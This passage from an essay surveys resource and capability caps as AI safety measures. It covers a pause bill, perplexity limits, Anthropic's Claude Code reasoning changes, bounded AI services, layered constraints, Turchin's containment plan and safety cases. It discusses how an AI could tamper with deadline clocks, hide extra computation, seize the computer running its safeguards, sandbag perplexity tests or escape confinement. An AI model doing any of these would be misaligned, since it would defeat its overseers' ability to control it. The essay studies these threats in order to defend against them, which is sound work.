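The bill would also punish attempts to "circumvent" the pause. This could cover a developer who divides a training run, without Congress having to foresee every method of evasion. But developers would risk prison under a rule with unclear limits, and some might avoid legitimate research as a result.

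The bill is unlikely to become law soon. President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI. Democrats won control of Congress in November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects them to have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even with every Democrat's vote, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a bill with that much support might be too weak to be useful.

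An American cap would also not apply abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the specialised chip supply chain gives governments real leverage, and that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. It is still fairly pessimistic about restraint within one country, and more pessimistic about restraint between countries.

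The White House has preferred voluntary promises. In September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence that contains no cap. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt controls and audits, and that the accord does not legally oblige them to.

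Fist and colleagues, who work at or with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would base any limit on how far AI has automated AI research. If automation passed a dangerous level, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. This approach targets the danger more directly than a compute cap does, but measuring how much of a company's research is done by AI is much harder than counting operations. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

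Some AI companies now say they want limits too. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. This delays the training without limiting its size, and Anthropic admits that smaller research projects will make up some of the lost time. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

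A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a more exact measure. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between ten equally likely options, and a lower score means better predictions. Developers would promise not to go beyond the limit until researchers had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

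A perplexity limit would avoid the main weakness of a compute cap, because an algorithm that improved a model's predictions would bring the model closer to the limit even if it used no extra computation. But the result depends on which text the testers choose, and a developer could make a model predict that text badly on purpose. Training a model to reason, or giving it more time to think, can also make it much more capable without improving its perplexity. Pachocki therefore suggests using other measurements as well. He has not said what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

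## Is a capped system still useful, and what does a cap add to other safeguards?

Whether developers accept a cap, by law or by choice, depends partly on how much less useful it makes their systems. In the forum exchange *Safe AIs through engineering principles*, one participant compares AI with a nuclear reactor, which would be lighter and more powerful if it ran permanently on the edge of an accident. Electricians likewise fit fuses that cut the power before the wiring reaches its limit. The participant wants AI systems "so limited that they are inherently safe". One example is a cap on memory. A nanorobot with too little memory to hold its own blueprint could not copy itself out of control, as long as the blueprint stayed on larger computers.

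Another participant replies that such an AI would be proportionately less useful, whereas a safe and very capable AI could help cure diseases and stop other people from releasing a dangerous one. The first participant thinks limited systems could do the same work more slowly. The second answers that people with slide rules could also do it, given enough time.

Delay matters more for some of these uses than others. A cure that arrives two years late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, but a defence that arrives after an attack may be worthless. The comparison with fuses also assumes knowledge that AI developers lack. Electricians know the current at which a wire overheats, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI, which is why Bostrom's dilemma arises. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* observes that it is easy to design AIs that are probably safe but can't do anything very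 impressive.

### What happened when Anthropic made its model think less

Users objected when Anthropic limited reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program seem frozen. It later called the change "the wrong tradeoff". It restored the higher setting on 7 April, after users said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose less for simple tasks.

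Two other changes affected the program that spring. From 26 March, a bug made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, so it seemed forgetful and used up customers' allowances faster. On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. LeadDev reports that this made its programming measurably worse, and that Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the company reset usage limits for all subscribers.

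The bug appeared while the lower setting was still in force, so we can't tell from the complaints how much the lower effort alone hurt users. The setting was also much milder than a hard cap, because it was a default that users could change, yet it lasted only 34 days. A safety cap would have a more important purpose than keeping the screen responsive, but customers would notice the worse answers but not the accidents it prevented, so a company under pressure from them would find it easy to raise the cap.

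### Tasks that need little

The users' request also supports the case for limits, since they were willing to accept less reasoning on simple tasks. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly notes that people often use chatbots to look up facts, summarise text or suggest ideas, which doesn't usually require the most intelligent model available. It recommends research on matching a system's intelligence to the difficulty and danger of each use.

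They treat a resource cap, which limits a system's intelligence, as one of three ways to make the system easier to control. The other two are restricting what it may do by itself and how many fields it covers, since the hardest systems to control combine intelligence, autonomy and generality. A robotic lawnmower is highly autonomous, but it is safe because it can do little except mow.

The contributors also describe drawbacks. Methods for keeping dangerous abilities out of a system are not always reliable and may leave it unable to compete with others. "Unlearning", which suppresses a model's abilities in a chosen field, also removes some beneficial uses, and people can often restore those abilities with further training. Limiting each system separately leaves a gap, because someone can split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests and combine the answers.

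In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) bases a model of advanced AI on bounded work. He expects many specialised services, including services that develop other services, to do what people usually imagine a single general agent doing. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In the talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that AI systems already did roughly what someone wanted within such bounds.

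A bounded service can be highly capable. Superintelligent translation, for example, would be a bounded service even though it requires detailed knowledge of history, engineering and science. In 2015 Drexler wanted to restrict what each specialist knew, but the 2019 report argues that a system can know a great deal about the world and still keep safely to its task.

But limits on each service would not limit the whole collection. Drexler accepts that AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that his model reduces the problem of controlling such agents but does not solve it.

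*What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, a discussion of bounded work, uses the design of a fusion reactor as an example. One participant proposes dividing the thousands of person-years of engineering into short, self-contained tasks with time limits. Another objects that checking each piece does not protect against dangers nobody has imagined. The first replies that people could do every piece themselves, so none should contain such a danger. This is only partly reassuring, because people also build dangerous things out of ordinary steps.

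Another reply in the same discussion is that developers have strong incentives to use AI for long projects, for subjects that people struggle to understand, and for work that moves faster than people can supervise. Recent events support this objection. The Singapore Consensus describes a sharp rise in the use of AI agents during 2025, along with growing autonomy. After large language models arrived, Drexler still thought the abstract model in *Reframing Superintelligence* fitted reality quite well, though the technology had developed very differently from what he expected.

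### Constraints that need not be perfect

Even if a cap tight enough to guarantee safety would make a system useless, a looser one might still help when combined with other measures. *Chaining the evil genie* argues that constraints can work even if each has a loophole. An AI would need more ability to take over the world while obeying constraints than it would without them, and each added constraint raises the level needed. Since more intelligent systems are harder to build, the first AGIs will probably fall below that level if developers add enough constraints.

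As an example, the post gives an AI the goal of making at most a million paperclips within a year, for under $10,000, without causing any deaths or shortening the lives of any group by more than ten years. Each limit blocks a strategy that another would allow. The deadline prevents the AI from hiding for decades while it grows stronger. The ban on causing deaths rules out releasing self-copying machines that would keep working after the AI had stopped.

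These limits are part of the AI's goal, and the post acknowledges that a system might tamper with the clock that measures its deadline. A hard cap puts the deadline outside the system. It can also widen the gap between what the system can do and what a takeover requires, because less computation makes the system less capable and less time means it would need more capability to succeed.

Limits reduce an AI's usefulness most on long projects. A commenter points out that an AI that considers only the next minute will be bad at long-term planning. The post's author replies that even generous limits help. A maximum of a trillion paperclips would hardly affect a factory, but it would remove most of what the AI could gain by taking over the world. This works only if the limit is part of the AI's goals. If it isn't, a hard cap generous enough to allow a takeover gives the AI no reason to avoid one.

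The argument also assumes that early systems will be useful without already being far more capable than they need to be. If progress came in small steps, developers could stop before reaching Y, but some steps are large. For example, two newer models far exceeded AISI's estimate of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete on a small token budget. Completing hacking tasks falls far short of taking over the world, so this does not mean that Y is close, but developers cannot count on approaching it gradually. Another commenter thinks speed alone could make an early AGI overwhelmingly capable, a worry that a speed cap would address directly.

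The same commenter's main objection is that constraints fail together. If a wall of red bricks has a 50% chance of stopping an attacker, adding a wall of blue bricks does not reduce the attacker's chance to 25%, because whatever gets through one will probably get through the other. The people who design the constraints share ideas and blind spots, so a method that none of them has considered may defeat the whole set.

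A small chance that all the safeguards fail from a shared cause can matter more than the chance that they fail independently. If three safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, all three will fail in 1 of every 1,000 cases on average. But if in 5% of cases the system gains control of the computer that runs all three, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%, which is fifty times higher.

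The post answers that conquering medieval France in one second would be nearly impossible, however inventive the invader. This is a good reason to include a time limit, which, unlike another wall, restricts every method of attack. A hard cap may also fail for different reasons than a model's training does. A cleverly worded request can get past a trained refusal, but it does not change a counter on a separate machine. This benefit disappears if the same administrator, or the same compromised computer, controls both safeguards.

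### Using a powerful system only rarely

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) uses a nuclear power plant as the model for combining dozens of safeguards. "Treacherous turn" is Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that has seemed cooperative starts to work against its owners. The safeguards form four layers: safe design, limits and alarms that catch the system as it turns, isolation from the outside world, and emergency measures if it escapes.

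He also proposes limiting how often anyone runs the most powerful system. Each question to it, or each action by it, carries some risk of catastrophe. If the risk is p each time and the uses are independent:

chance of no catastrophe in n uses = (1 − p)^n

If each use of a system carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely is about 90%, but it falls to 37% for 10,000 uses. Turchin would therefore save the system for problems that nothing else can solve, and use it to turn other problems into work for simpler AI. For example, researchers might run the system once to write a specialised program that searches for life-extending drugs. They would still have to check and limit that program.

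p is hard to estimate. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, 30 times the number of uses in Turchin's example. They could test weaker versions, but those might behave differently. The formula also assumes that every use carries the same independent risk. If the system is hostile from the start, limiting its uses gives it fewer opportunities to cause harm, but one may be enough. Turchin accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would be unsafe to run even once, so he wants to limit its intelligence as well.

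In his plan, resource caps also help expose hidden activity. He would limit the time, energy and calculations available for each problem, and sound an alarm if the system exceeded any limit. He says an AI that secretly built a model of itself in order to improve would more than double its computation. If its assigned work already used 90% of the cap, it could not do both without exceeding the cap. This requires a cap close to what the task needs, so a harmless task that turned out to be difficult would also set off the alarm.

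Turchin lists about 30 measures for confining an AI. If each had a 90% chance of failing, and they failed independently, the chance of all of them failing would be about 4%. But he reports the objection that a powerful enough agent would get through every stage or find a way around them all. He concludes that the combination might hold an AI of roughly human level, but not a superintelligence. He guesses that a system equal to about ten people working together could be both useful and safe, while one equal to more than 1,000 could break most of the defences. He calls the lower figure intuitive and gives no calculation for either.

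Turchin expects containment to fail eventually, even for weaker systems, if millions of them run for many years. If each system has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping in a year, the chance that at least one of a million systems escapes that year is about 63%. He therefore sees confinement as a way to get limited use from a few systems, not as a permanent solution.

He also acknowledges that a full version might take hundreds or thousands of people several years and cost billions of dollars, and that new kinds of AI could make it obsolete before it is finished. Meanwhile, less careful competitors would gain an advantage. The safeguards might also encourage their owners to run more dangerous experiments, much as he thinks helmets encourage people to ride faster.

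### A cap in a safety case

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI. Each claim needs evidence and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

One type in their scheme is the "capability-limited" claim, which holds that a system is safe because of something it cannot do. The limit may be intrinsic, meaning that it comes from the model itself, or control-based, meaning that it comes from the design around the model. Their control-based examples include a system that cannot reach the internet and one that can use only approved tools. A resource cap would fit in this group. A sample claim might be:

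*System X can process at most 5 million tokens on any task, and with that budget it cannot complete a network attack that would take an expert 20 hours.*

| What the developer must establish | Evidence needed | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The counter stops every task at 5 million tokens | Inspection or proof of the counter; attempts by outsiders to exceed it | After any change to the counter or its hardware |
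| The count includes helpers, other models and work continued from earlier runs | A list of everything the system can reach; tests that divide one task among several runs | When the system gets a new tool or connection |
| The system cannot complete the attack within the limit | Repeated attempts by skilled testers using the best available software | When the model changes or someone finds a better method |
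| Nobody can raise the limit or run a copy without it | Records of who can change the limit; tests of the security around the model's parameters | When staff or security arrangements change |

The last row reflects Lee and colleagues' requirement, for arguments of this kind, that nobody steal the model or modify the system to release its dangerous abilities. The developer of an open-weight model could not claim to meet this requirement, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the counter.

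Engineers can prove that a simple device stops at a fixed number, so the evidence that the counter works can be very strong. The evidence that an attack will fail is weaker, because it depends on testers failing to find a method that works. A cap makes the testers' job more manageable because they can test with the largest budget that any user will have for a task. Without a cap, an attacker could use ten times as many tokens as the testers did and succeed where they failed.

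Lee and colleagues want developers to state in advance which changes would require them to recheck a claim. This matters especially for a cap, because a better way of using the same 5 million tokens could make the sample claim false even if the counter still worked perfectly. At most about a tenth of the 112 studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring of the system in use.
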